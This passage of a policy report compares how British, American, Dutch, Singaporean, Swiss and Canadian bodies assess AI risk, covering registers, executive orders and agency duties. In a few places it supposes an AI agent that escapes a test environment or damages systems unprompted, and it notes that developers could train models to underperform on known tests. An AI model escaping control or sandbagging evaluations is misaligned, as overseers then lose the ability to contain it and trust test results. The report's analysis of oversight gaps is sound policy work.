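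On the same day, the Cabinet Office published a progress report on its resilience plan, in which AI appears under longer-term challenges. Officials described overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and warned that realistic deepfakes could divide communities. The guide to the register uses a cyber attack as its worked example of how AI affects an existing risk. AI as a weapon is therefore included where departments score risks and write plans, while most of its effects on work and trust are in a general description of the future. As a result, the security view of AI has much more influence on planning than the civilian view. This is partly sensible, because a slow loss of jobs doesn't call for an emergency response.

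The rule that risk owners must show how chronic risks contribute to emergencies matters more for AI than any of the new entries. The rule covers chronic risks "as set out in the Chronic Risks Analysis", whose AI chapter leaves out loss of control. An official who follows the rule literally would consider criminals using AI to attack a power company, but nothing in the chapter would prompt them to consider an AI agent that damages the company's systems without being told to.

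### How evidence moves between the bodies

AISI produces most of the government's own evidence on what frontier models can do. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings inform daily contact with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the results come from controlled tests and are not an assessment of real-world risks today.

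Turning a test result into a risk assessment also requires evidence from the NCSC and the Home Office about who might misuse the model, and from operators about what would fail. Evaluation also tends to lag behind deployment. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, an interviewee named Wallich points out that AISI sees some models before release, but some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using them.

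The best-documented case of evidence moving is from April 2026, when ministers included AISI's finding about the hacking ability of models such as Mythos in an open letter to business leaders. WiredGov notes that the letter coincided with a separate one in the *Financial Times* from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. Horne gave matching advice, urging organisations to raise their basic standards of security. Nobody outside government can tell whether the finding changed the score of any cyber risk in the NSRA, or whether officials at the NCSC or the Home Office disagreed with AISI about what it meant.

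Evidence from civilian departments takes a different route. Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reported that the government planned in 2023 to create a central mechanism to monitor AI risks, and DSIT's Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) appears to be the result. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs shared digital services, encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with GDS and CAIRF. The two teams can then decide which risks to study more closely for causes and remedies.

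The toolkit only "encourages" departments to share their logs, although this is the main way a benefits office or a prison service would report its experience with AI. A department that fears criticism could withhold its log, and one that uses AI carelessly might not have a log. The toolkit gives no count of the departments that take part. If the most careful departments are also the most likely to share, CAIRF would get an overly positive picture of how well government handles AI.

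The defence contribution is even harder to trace. Jarvis said that DSIT's register covered defence, but did not say whether the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body, supplied evidence for it. Narayan said that AISI works with the national security community and government experts, but did not name any of them. The government has good reasons to keep the content of such exchanges secret, but weaker reasons to withhold the names of the bodies involved, since it has already named the intelligence agencies as partners in its Laboratory for AI Security Research.

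All these routes should eventually lead to the Cabinet Office. Its COBR Directorate, formed in 2025 from a unit for long-term resilience and a unit for crisis response, runs the national resilience system. The Cabinet Office's national security staff coordinate the agenda of the National Security Council, the main ministerial committee on security, and help resolve disagreements between departments. The UK Government says a separate committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), has overseen longer-term resilience since July 2024. Either committee could compare an intelligence judgement about AI with a health department's account of its own weak points, but their papers and minutes are confidential.

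Officials have published joint assessments on other subjects. The Cabinet Office cites the *Nature Security Assessment* of ecosystem collapse, which combined scientific evidence, structured expert judgement and national security analysis. The government followed it with a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning. The energy department, the energy regulator, the electricity system operator and the NCSC also produced a joint cyber security strategy for the energy sector in June 2026. For AI, the closest public equivalent is four pages of the Chronic Risks Analysis. AI changes faster than ecosystems, which makes a long joint study harder to keep current but early-warning indicators more useful.

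### The break-up of DSIT

Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, days after the new register came out. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the end of DSIT as a separate department on 21 July. A day later, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) confirmed that AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation would join the business department. GDS, telecoms, online safety and disinformation would go to the culture department, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP).

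Of these moves, AISI's matters most for the national assessment because it puts the people who test frontier models in the same department as the people who run the NSRA. Worrying test results can therefore reach the NSRA team more easily. The Cabinet Office also coordinates emergency responses and supports the National Security Council, so it suits AISI better than a science ministry if the aim is to combine security and civilian evidence.

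But the reorganisation separated other functions that had been together. GDS and CAIRF, the two teams the toolkit tells departments to share their AI risks with, were both part of DSIT. GDS is now in the culture department. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet does not name a new department for CAIRF or the AI risk register. Both may well have followed AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, but the register, the only document known to cover the full range of AI risks, has had no publicly named owner since July. Any risks that DSIT owned in the NSRA also needed a new lead department.

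In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) argued that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across government, and reported that experts' first reactions were divided. The fact sheet partly supports Ball's argument, since the subjects of the old AI risk register now belong to at least four departments. Scattering could help risk assessment, though, because fraud officials at DWP, which pays out benefits, may notice AI-assisted fraud sooner than a technology ministry would. This works only if someone collects what officials find, which was CAIRF's job.

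The stated purpose of the new arrangements was at first mostly economic. The fact sheet describes an AI Taskforce at the centre of government that would drive AI strategy and pursue growth, prosperity and better public services, but it does not mention risk. By the autumn the emphasis had changed. Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) presented the AI minister's new seat at the cabinet table as a sign that the government took the dangers seriously. On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which the prime minister will chair, to handle both the opportunities and the safety of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

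The committee could give British AI assessment the single owner it has lacked. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how the committee would relate to the National Security Council or its resilience committee, or whether it would receive the AI risk register. Ministers can weigh only the evidence that officials bring them, and a prime minister who chairs many meetings will not have time to look for what is missing.

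The AI Security Institute (2026) also wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A letter like this can reach a prime minister within days, while the NSRA's scoring and challenge panels probably take longer. But it gives only one technical body's view, so Burnham would need other officials to explain which public services would fail if the safety methods did, and how long those services could run without computers.

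### Does the chronic label deny AI an emergency plan?

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Tech Monitor reported that officials described its implications as "spanning chronic and acute", and that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to the dangers. But officials classed AI as a chronic risk and have kept it there since. Critics of the label argue it keeps AI out of the process that produces emergency plans.

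Once a lead department has a worst-case scenario and plans for it, officials can rehearse the response. In Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, national and local bodies worked through a scenario over three main days. The Cabinet Office is also setting up independent panels to examine the plans for the most serious crises, and ran a pilot in December 2025. Officials cannot rehearse the response to a chronic risk in the same way, because it is a trend. It gets a chapter with examples of possible remedies instead.

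The UK Government replies that AI doesn't need a separate route into the assessment, because it enters through the acute risks it makes worse. The government says it prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share, regardless of their cause. A separate plan for AI-assisted cyber attacks would mostly repeat the existing plan for cyber attacks, and two overlapping plans could be worse than one in an emergency.

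The government's side of this argument is stronger for misuse by people. In late November 2026 attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. The prime minister ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and a rapid review of cyber defences in every department. Ministers would probably have done much the same if the attackers had used no AI. The department most needed better defences beforehand, and an entry headed "AI" would not have provided them.

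The reply is weaker for AI agents that act without a human attacker, and officials have more or less conceded this. In October the Cabinet Office said that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to respond to. It said that responding would require new expertise and capabilities, and that the NCSC and AISI had begun working on how to respond. This suggests that the existing plans for acute risks are not enough.

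Officials planning for a cyber attack assume there is an attacker they can identify, block and perhaps arrest. With a runaway agent, they might instead need to reach the company that made the model, find where copies are running, and decide who has the power to make a hospital or a bank disconnect a system it depends on. They would want to settle these questions in advance. Some of these steps would also help after an AI-assisted attack, so the work would be useful even if agents turned out to be easier to control than AISI fears.

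Spreading AI across other risks also makes its total effect hard to see. Suppose that AI adds a separate 1% chance of an emergency under each of ten entries in the register. A risk that rises from 2% to 3% keeps the same likelihood score, so ten departments could each report correctly that little had changed. If the ten chances are independent, the chance of at least one AI-related emergency is:

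1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

As a single entry, that would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood. The ten risks are probably not independent, because the same few models could affect all of them at once. That would make it less likely that at least one emergency happens, but more likely that several happen together. No department can see this from its own entry. Risk owners must provide evidence of AI's contribution, which gives the Cabinet Office the material for this kind of calculation. However, the evidence is in the classified assessment, and the guide does not say that anyone does the calculation.

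The critics are therefore right that there is a gap, but probably wrong to blame the label. Climate change is also a chronic risk, and the register has separate entries for heatwaves and three kinds of flooding. The increasing reliance on digital platforms is another chronic risk in the 2025 analysis, and in 2026 it gained an acute counterpart, "digital resilience failure". AI could keep its chronic label and also have an acute entry for a specific event that a department can describe, score and rehearse, which it now lacks.

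The digital example also shows why this might take a long time. Officials cite an IT outage in July 2024 as the source of lessons for the new entry, which appeared in July 2026. Even with a real event to study, they took two years, which is slow for a technology whose abilities change within months. The Cabinet Office's list of cross-government responses in the year to July 2026 includes storms, terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, but no AI incident. The plan announced in October to look at how organisations could report near misses would help officials learn from events that did little harm.

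An acute entry for AI might draw attention away from other scenarios, as the influenza scenario did before Covid-19. It would also need an owner, and responsibility for AI is not yet settled. The Cabinet Office may have an easier option from 2027, when it plans to start applying the results of its current review of the NSRA's method. The review is partly meant to allow several scenarios for each risk, so officials could keep the present cyber attack scenarios and add one in which an AI agent does the damage and there is no attacker.

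## How does the United States divide the work between agencies?

The United States has no public counterpart to the British National Risk Register, and it is unclear whether a classified one exists. Several agencies each assess part of the AI problem, for different readers and over different periods. In June 2026 the White House quickly brought some of them together to work on cyber attacks and gave them named duties, but much of their work is secret.

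### The missing register

The United States had no single register that served as a national risk assessment in March 2025, the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) noted. President Trump ordered one that month. The White House gave the national security adviser 240 days to coordinate a National Risk Register that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, related systems and the people who use them. Intelligence agencies and private investors would both have used the results.

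The register was due by 14 November 2025, according to the legal briefing *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. It is unclear whether officials finished it, and neither of the two main presidential directives on AI of June 2026 refers to it.

Even a finished register would cover less than the British one because it is limited to infrastructure. It would include an AI-assisted attack on a water company, but probably not a slow loss of jobs. In the same order, Trump told officials to "move away from an all-hazards approach". All-hazards planning, the British practice of preparing for consequences that many emergencies share, is a large part of the reason for listing floods and cyberattacks in one document. A combined list would be less useful if officials planned for each danger separately, although they could still use it to allocate money.

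Earlier efforts came closer to the British model. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared natural disasters, accidents and attacks in a Strategic National Risk Assessment and published a summary of the classified results. AI was not on its list of events. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 then required DHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The research organisation RAND did this work for them and published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. It covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change.

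RAND's study is the closest thing to an official American comparison of AI with other national dangers. But RAND finished it about 18 months before AISI reported on Mythos's hacking ability. The Act calls for a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is not due until the 2030s.

FEMA also runs the National Risk Index, which communities use to look up their exposure to natural disasters. The index does not cover AI, but its record shows that agencies need to do more than publish a risk score. According to *Disaster Risk* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, the index does not help emergency managers apply its information. FEMA also does not ask users whether they find it valuable.

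### What the intelligence agencies report

U.S. law requires an annual report on worldwide threats to the country. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), the group of agencies that includes the CIA, published the latest Annual Threat Assessment in March 2026. The report focuses on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year, while a British department scoring an attack looks two years ahead.

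AI has a much larger part in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment than in the 2024 and 2025 editions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The analysts call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and name China as the most capable competitor. They report that AI has influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a shift towards treating technology as a contest between states, with AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power.

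Defense One observes that the analysts treat AI less as a threat of its own than as a force that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. This is close to the British treatment of AI as a chronic risk and has the same weakness, because it leaves no obvious place for an AI system that does harm with no adversary behind it. The analysts come closest to covering such a case when they warn that autonomy in warfare needs careful human engineering before anyone deploys it broadly.

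The biggest omission is disinformation. At the hearing that accompanied the 2024 edition, Brett Holmgren, then the State Department's intelligence chief, said that generative AI would make election interference easier for groups with few resources. Defense One found no meaningful mention of the subject in the 2026 report or hearing, and linked the change to the Trump administration's dismantling of efforts against misinformation, including the closure of a State Department office. The public report doesn't show whether the analysts think the threat has shrunk or have stopped reporting on it. British officials evidently still worry about some form of election interference, since they added interference in the democratic process to their register four months later.

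The National Interest (2026), a foreign policy magazine, gave the analysis of cyber threats a strong grade but criticized the document for hedging on specific operations that adversaries are already conducting. Some of that hedging is probably unavoidable in an unclassified report.

The assessment also came out at an unlucky time, the month before AISI reported on Mythos, and the next annual edition is not due until 2027. The president can get classified updates at any time, but a water company has to rely on what the agencies publish.

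### CISA and the infrastructure view

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, takes an approach similar to British emergency planning. It defends most civilian federal networks and coordinates risk assessment across 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In 2019 it published a list of 55 national critical functions, which are things the country has to keep doing, such as supplying water, providing medical care and conducting elections. An attack, a flood or a faulty update can each stop a function, so analysts who start from functions don't have to decide first whether an AI failure is a threat or a hazard.

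For about a year, DHS also ran a shared process for assessing AI risks. An order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required the agencies responsible for each sector to assess AI risks annually and send DHS the results. DHS sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design and deploy those systems, so the same process covered both threats and hazards. The GAO reported in December 2024 that none of the first assessments had measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be.

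Better guidance might have fixed that, but Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The service, which writes briefings for Congress, sees an apparent shift since then from AI safety (such as making systems follow human values) to AI security (such as protecting them from attack). With the order gone, agencies no longer had a standing instruction to look at AI accidents in every sector.

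CISA's National Risk Management Center still leads AI risk assessments for infrastructure, according to Horizon's June 2026 guide, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The center may not have enough staff, however. Horizon reports that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director. Horizon had a reason to stress shortages, because the same post advertised a fellowship for placing technical staff in government, but losing that many people would hamper any agency.

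### The GAO's assessment

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, is the most open of the American products. The auditors read the literature and agency documents, interviewed officials, companies and academics, and held a meeting of experts over several days. British officials gathered evidence for the Chronic Risks Analysis in a similar way, though GAO dealt only with cybersecurity.

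Two of its cases show different effects of AI on the threat. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen login details. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so AI mostly helped the attacker work on a larger scale. In June investigators found a more sophisticated operation, in which AI agents searched security research for new techniques and tested malicious code against different security products. Basic precautions would probably have stopped much of the first attack, but would be less reliable against code already tested against common defences.

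The GAO also found that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in cyber attack or defence, which makes it hard to compare two agencies' assessments. One agency might test whether a model can find a flaw and another whether it can complete a whole attack, and both would call the result "cyber capability".

The assessment ends with 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information, more places to test AI, and human approval for consequential actions that an AI system starts. The GAO offers these to policymakers, who don't have to adopt them or explain why they haven't.

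### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, after Mythos had alarmed officials and banks. In Section 3, which covers frontier models, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process to test a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA is the American counterpart of GCHQ and is part of the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War.

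The order and its companion memorandum divide the main tasks as follows.

| Task | Who leads or decides | Who else has a named role |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the standards agency NIST |
| Designate a covered frontier model | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA director, others from the Defense Department |
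| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| Write an AI risk strategy for national security bodies | Director of National Intelligence, Defense Secretary, NSA director | Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, houses CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult NIST while they build the tests, but NIST is not on the list of people the NSA director consults about a designation. The director could still ask for CAISI's opinion at that stage, though section 3 does not require it, even though CAISI has experience testing such models.

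The order is also ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. It first directs the agencies to determine the threshold, then gives "such a determination" to the director. That could mean deciding where the threshold lies, which models cross it, or both. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) takes this to mean deciding which systems cross it. If the director also sets the threshold, the Treasury and CISA have much less influence than their place at the head of the order's section suggests.

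In outline, a company developing a model would ask the government whether the model qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government can also choose those partners together, so that a power company, for example, can look for weaknesses in its own systems before the model is released more widely.

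Every step is voluntary. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still meet the order's terms. Washington Technology reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days. The cut may matter less than it seems, because the period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the public release could come weeks later. But the Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement could miss important risks if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short.

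Trump also stated in Section 3 that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This stops agencies from using the section to create one, but does not limit their powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Horizon describes the Commerce Department's use of export controls that June to restrict foreign access to a specific model, which may be the same case. A developer that declines a voluntary review therefore has reason to consider what other action the government might take.

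Section 2 assigns the defensive work, most of it due within 30 days. CISA had to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems and make it easier for states, localities and infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals and community banks, to get security tools. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and confirm software flaws and decide which to fix first. The clearinghouse is more practical as joint work than a shared report, since its participants have to agree on which flaw to repair next. It needs money, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request for it in its 2027 budget.

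### The companion memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the "national security enterprise", meaning the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Its main purpose is to get them to adopt AI faster, but several of the tasks it sets amount to risk assessment.

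The Director of National Intelligence, the Defense Secretary and the NSA director had to develop a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices, within 120 days (by 3 October 2026). Officials also had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI systems. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI, and the State Department must work out how to share the findings with allies. A classified annex was due within 90 days. It is unclear which of these deadlines officials met.

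The memorandum defines AI incident response broadly. The definition covers both intentional and unintentional loss of performance or data, and mentions technical malfunctions as well as hostile attacks. It therefore applies both to an AI system that fails by itself on a military network and to one that a foreign agency has sabotaged. The published British method has no equivalent rule for AI. But the US definition is for the national security enterprise, so it doesn't give a civilian hospital a clearer way to report a faulty diagnostic model.

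The list of recipients is narrower and includes the secretaries of the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, but not those of Commerce, Health or Labor. Under the memorandum, officials are to keep their AI rules consistent with civilian ones where appropriate, which should prevent some contradictions. The memorandum contains no instruction to agree on which risks matter most, which is harder.

### After the deadline

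Officials say they met the 1 August deadline for the benchmark and the framework, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. A few days later, Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how people develop and use advanced AI even while many details stayed confidential.

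As of 10 September, the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question could determine which models AISI in London sees and when.

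Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train a model to do badly on tests they had seen, and a published list of hacking tasks would help hackers. Neither reason applies to the number of models tested or the names of the agencies that see the results. Without those details, Congress can tell that officials met a deadline but cannot easily judge whether the framework works.

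CAISI's position is particularly hard to establish. Before the order, it had voluntary agreements to test unreleased models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The new assessments may build on that work. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing before release, which seems to give CAISI's agreements little weight. The agreements did have limits. The Congressional Research Service says that NIST's earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies.

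In June Horizon reported signs that some evaluation work was moving from CAISI to bodies such as the NSA, while OpenAI and others lobbied to give CAISI a more central role. Horizon also cited reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, so the two may divide the tests in practice. The framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not reliably tell whether CAISI had gained or lost work.

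The next public step put more responsibility on the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to a one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord sets out four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The evaluators could produce useful evidence for a national assessment, but only if the companies pass the results on. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

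On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The new term doesn't change any agency's duties, but it will make risk assessments from different years harder to compare, since a search for the old term may miss the newer documents.

Congress could give the system a firmer basis. In July the Congressional Research Service pointed to the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and to a discussion draft on transparency and security testing for frontier models. Several experts the GAO consulted for its November report still named fragmented regulation as a key challenge.

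### Where the joint work stops

American agencies coordinate more on cyber attacks than their lack of a risk register would suggest. The NSA assesses what a model can do, other intelligence agencies study who might use it, CISA directs the defence of civilian networks, and the Treasury coordinates repairs. Each has a named task, and most of the tasks had deadlines. In some ways this is better than the British arrangement before July, when DSIT had an AI risk register but little authority over other bodies.

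This division of work is weakest at producing evidence about consequences. Trump mentioned rural hospitals in the order as places that need better security tools, but gave the Health Department no task. CISA can advise a hospital on which flaw to fix, but it is less able to estimate how many patients would be harmed if the hospital's systems were down for a month. The Treasury's role gives banks strong representation in the clearinghouse, while no department with similar influence represents hospitals there.

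Biology is the clearest example of a serious risk that the new process does not cover. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. CAISI's voluntary agreements do cover biological risks, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have relevant expertise and secure facilities. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested that the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies could evaluate AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Neither the order nor the memorandum names a body to combine these organisations' knowledge with health officials' knowledge of hospitals and vaccines.

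Horizon expects an AI breakthrough in biology to bring in a different set of agencies, much as Mythos brought in the Treasury, which had little to do with AI policy six months earlier. The Treasury's involvement showed that the American system can reorganise quickly after a shock. An outbreak would leave less time to reorganise, because officials can send out a software patch within days, but a vaccine usually takes months or longer to develop and distribute.

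Responsibility for loss of control is only partly assigned. NSPM-11 requires national security bodies to make sure that the AI they adopt is controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and correct it when necessary. This requirement applies to systems the government uses. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and damaged a bank, the response would probably involve CISA, the Treasury and the FBI, which all know how to respond to an intrusion. But neither directive specifies which of them would assess the danger beforehand, or who would decide that a model had become too hard to control. The cyber benchmark would help only indirectly, by identifying models that could do a lot of damage if they escaped.

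Jobs and social effects are even further removed from the joint process. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work, so some civilian assessment may well be under way. The June directives show no route for its findings to reach the people who assess security risks. Those people might want the findings, for example, to judge whether sudden job losses in one region had made it easier for a foreign government to stir up unrest. The intelligence agencies used to discuss AI's part in disinformation before Congress every spring, but they have largely stopped.

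## How do other governments and the European Union assess AI risk?

The British government scores risks in one classified assessment and treats AI as something that makes them worse, while American agencies each study part of the problem. Other governments combine these two approaches in different ways or keep them separate. The Dutch come closest to a joint text because their research institutes and intelligence services write the national risk analysis together. The European Union has also promised a combined assessment, but its AI law keeps some of the evidence separate.

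### A network of authors in the Netherlands

The *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) is a government-wide analysis of risks to Dutch national security. The national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) commissioned it from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of seven organisations. Five do research: the public health institute RIVM, the applied science organisation TNO, the foreign policy institute Clingendael, the economics institute SEO and the research centre WODC. The other two are intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD.

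In Britain, a department scores its own risk, and outside experts challenge the score afterwards. The Dutch authors share responsibility for the text from the start, so a health scientist can question an intelligence judgement before it is final. Most of the research bodies also don't run the services they assess, so they have less reason than a ministry to play down a weakness. But they are not wholly independent, because a security official commissions the analysis and presumably has a say in what it covers.

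The Dutch used a narrower group for AI. The two intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, and the security coordinator, NCTV, wrote the main document, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", 2024), without the five research bodies. The three agencies may well have consulted civilian experts, but a health or economics institute that disagreed could not veto the wording.

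The three security bodies still covered many civilian issues. They organized the analysis by the national interests that AI could damage, including territorial, physical, economic and ecological security. They discussed AI in warfare and hackers' use of language models under territorial security, and dependence on large technology companies and countries that supply AI under economic security.

Like the American list of national critical functions, this arrangement lets analysts classify an AI failure without first deciding whether it is a threat or a hazard. The cause still matters for estimating how likely the failure is.

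The Dutch Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid followed its 2022 analysis with the *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), which maps the main developments since then and helps ministers adjust how they carry out the national security strategy. The Dutch government told parliament that the network saw a transition in four domains compared with 2022. In the government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), ministers confirmed that the 2022 analysis and the strategy based on it, which runs to 2029, remain the framework for the whole government.

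The foundation of Dutch security planning therefore dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Its age does limited harm, because floods and pandemics have not changed much since then and ministers can use the later documents for AI. The Dutch government cited the December 2024 analysis in a reply about general AI policy, so the security services' work reaches civilian policymakers. But even that analysis is two years old and predates models such as Mythos.

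When questions need a faster answer, Dutch ministers have used ordinary parliamentary replies. *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* (Van Weel and Aerts, 2026) is a single letter to two MPs from the minister of justice and security and the state secretary for the digital economy, sent after press reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. Two ministries had to agree on the wording, so the letter was in a sense written jointly, but the MPs' questions determined what it covered.

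### Singapore's shared platform

Singapore brings its agencies together earlier, while they are still collecting signs of change. Its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS) programme began in 2004. According to The Glass Room's *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)*, part of an exhibition about technology and privacy, the government developed the programme in consultation with John Poindexter, a former US national security adviser. Poindexter had earlier designed Total Information Awareness, a system meant for the United States after the September 2001 attacks.

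According to Ng's *Whole-of-Government Integrated Risk Management* (2013), Singapore's officials wanted RAHS to detect new threats and opportunities, give agencies a common technical platform, and reduce the effects of information overload and biased thinking. RAHS was part of a larger system that also included a National Security Risk Register and a Centre for Strategic Futures, the hub for work on the long-term future. The subjects ranged from terrorism and pandemics to energy and food security. Ng's presentation is 13 years old, and Singapore may have reorganized some of these bodies since.

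Ng said that Singapore had built scenario planning into its yearly strategic planning and budget cycles. This link to the budget is probably the most useful feature for a civilian department, because officials are more likely to fund a response to a warning that arrives while they are writing next year's budget than to one in a free-standing report.

Even on a common platform, a health ministry and an intelligence service can draw opposite conclusions from the same signals. Someone then has to choose between them or record the disagreement. Singapore's register could be used for this, but the government does not appear to publish it, so outsiders can't see whether it has an entry for AI or who is responsible for that entry.

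Outsiders can see how ministers talk about AI risk. GovInsider's *A Greek myth clouds Singapore’s blue sky AI ambitions* quotes the senior minister of state Tan Kiat How as telling Parliament in May 2026 that the government had not yet seen fully autonomous AI agents carry out whole attack campaigns, but that "it was a matter of time". Tan also described Mythos as part of a continuum and not a sudden, singular event. Horizon scanning should produce this kind of statement, but the article does not make clear whether Tan's view came from RAHS, an intelligence service or the published tests of foreign institutes.

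### Separate charts in Switzerland, separate documents in Canada

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection is more open than British officials about the difference between threats and hazards. In its national risk analysis, experts estimate how often a natural disaster or an accident would occur, but for deliberate acts they judge only how plausible the scenario is. The office plots deliberate acts on a separate chart, while British officials put both kinds of risk on one grid.

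The Swiss chart avoids a false comparison, but it is less help to a minister choosing between funding flood defences and cyber defences. It also doesn't settle how to classify an AI agent that causes damage without an attacker, which would still have to go on one chart or the other. The 2020 edition covered 44 hazards, including a long power shortage and a cyber attack, but not AI. The Federal Intelligence Service publishes its own yearly report on threats to the country.

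Canada spreads its risk assessment across several documents. The public safety ministry's first National Risk Profile, published in 2023, concentrated on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the signals-intelligence agency, publishes a cyber threat assessment every two years. The edition for 2025 and 2026 treats AI as something that amplifies cyber threats. In 2024, Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight office, published a list of 35 possible disruptions, including AI "running wild" and people losing the ability to tell what is true.

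Each Canadian body writes about its own area of expertise. All of the results are public, which is not true in Britain or Singapore, but readers have to combine them themselves. For example, AI-assisted hacking and a collapse of trust in information are covered in different documents, with different time horizons and no common scale, so it is hard to judge which should worry Canada more.

### Ireland's assessment of AI in public bodies

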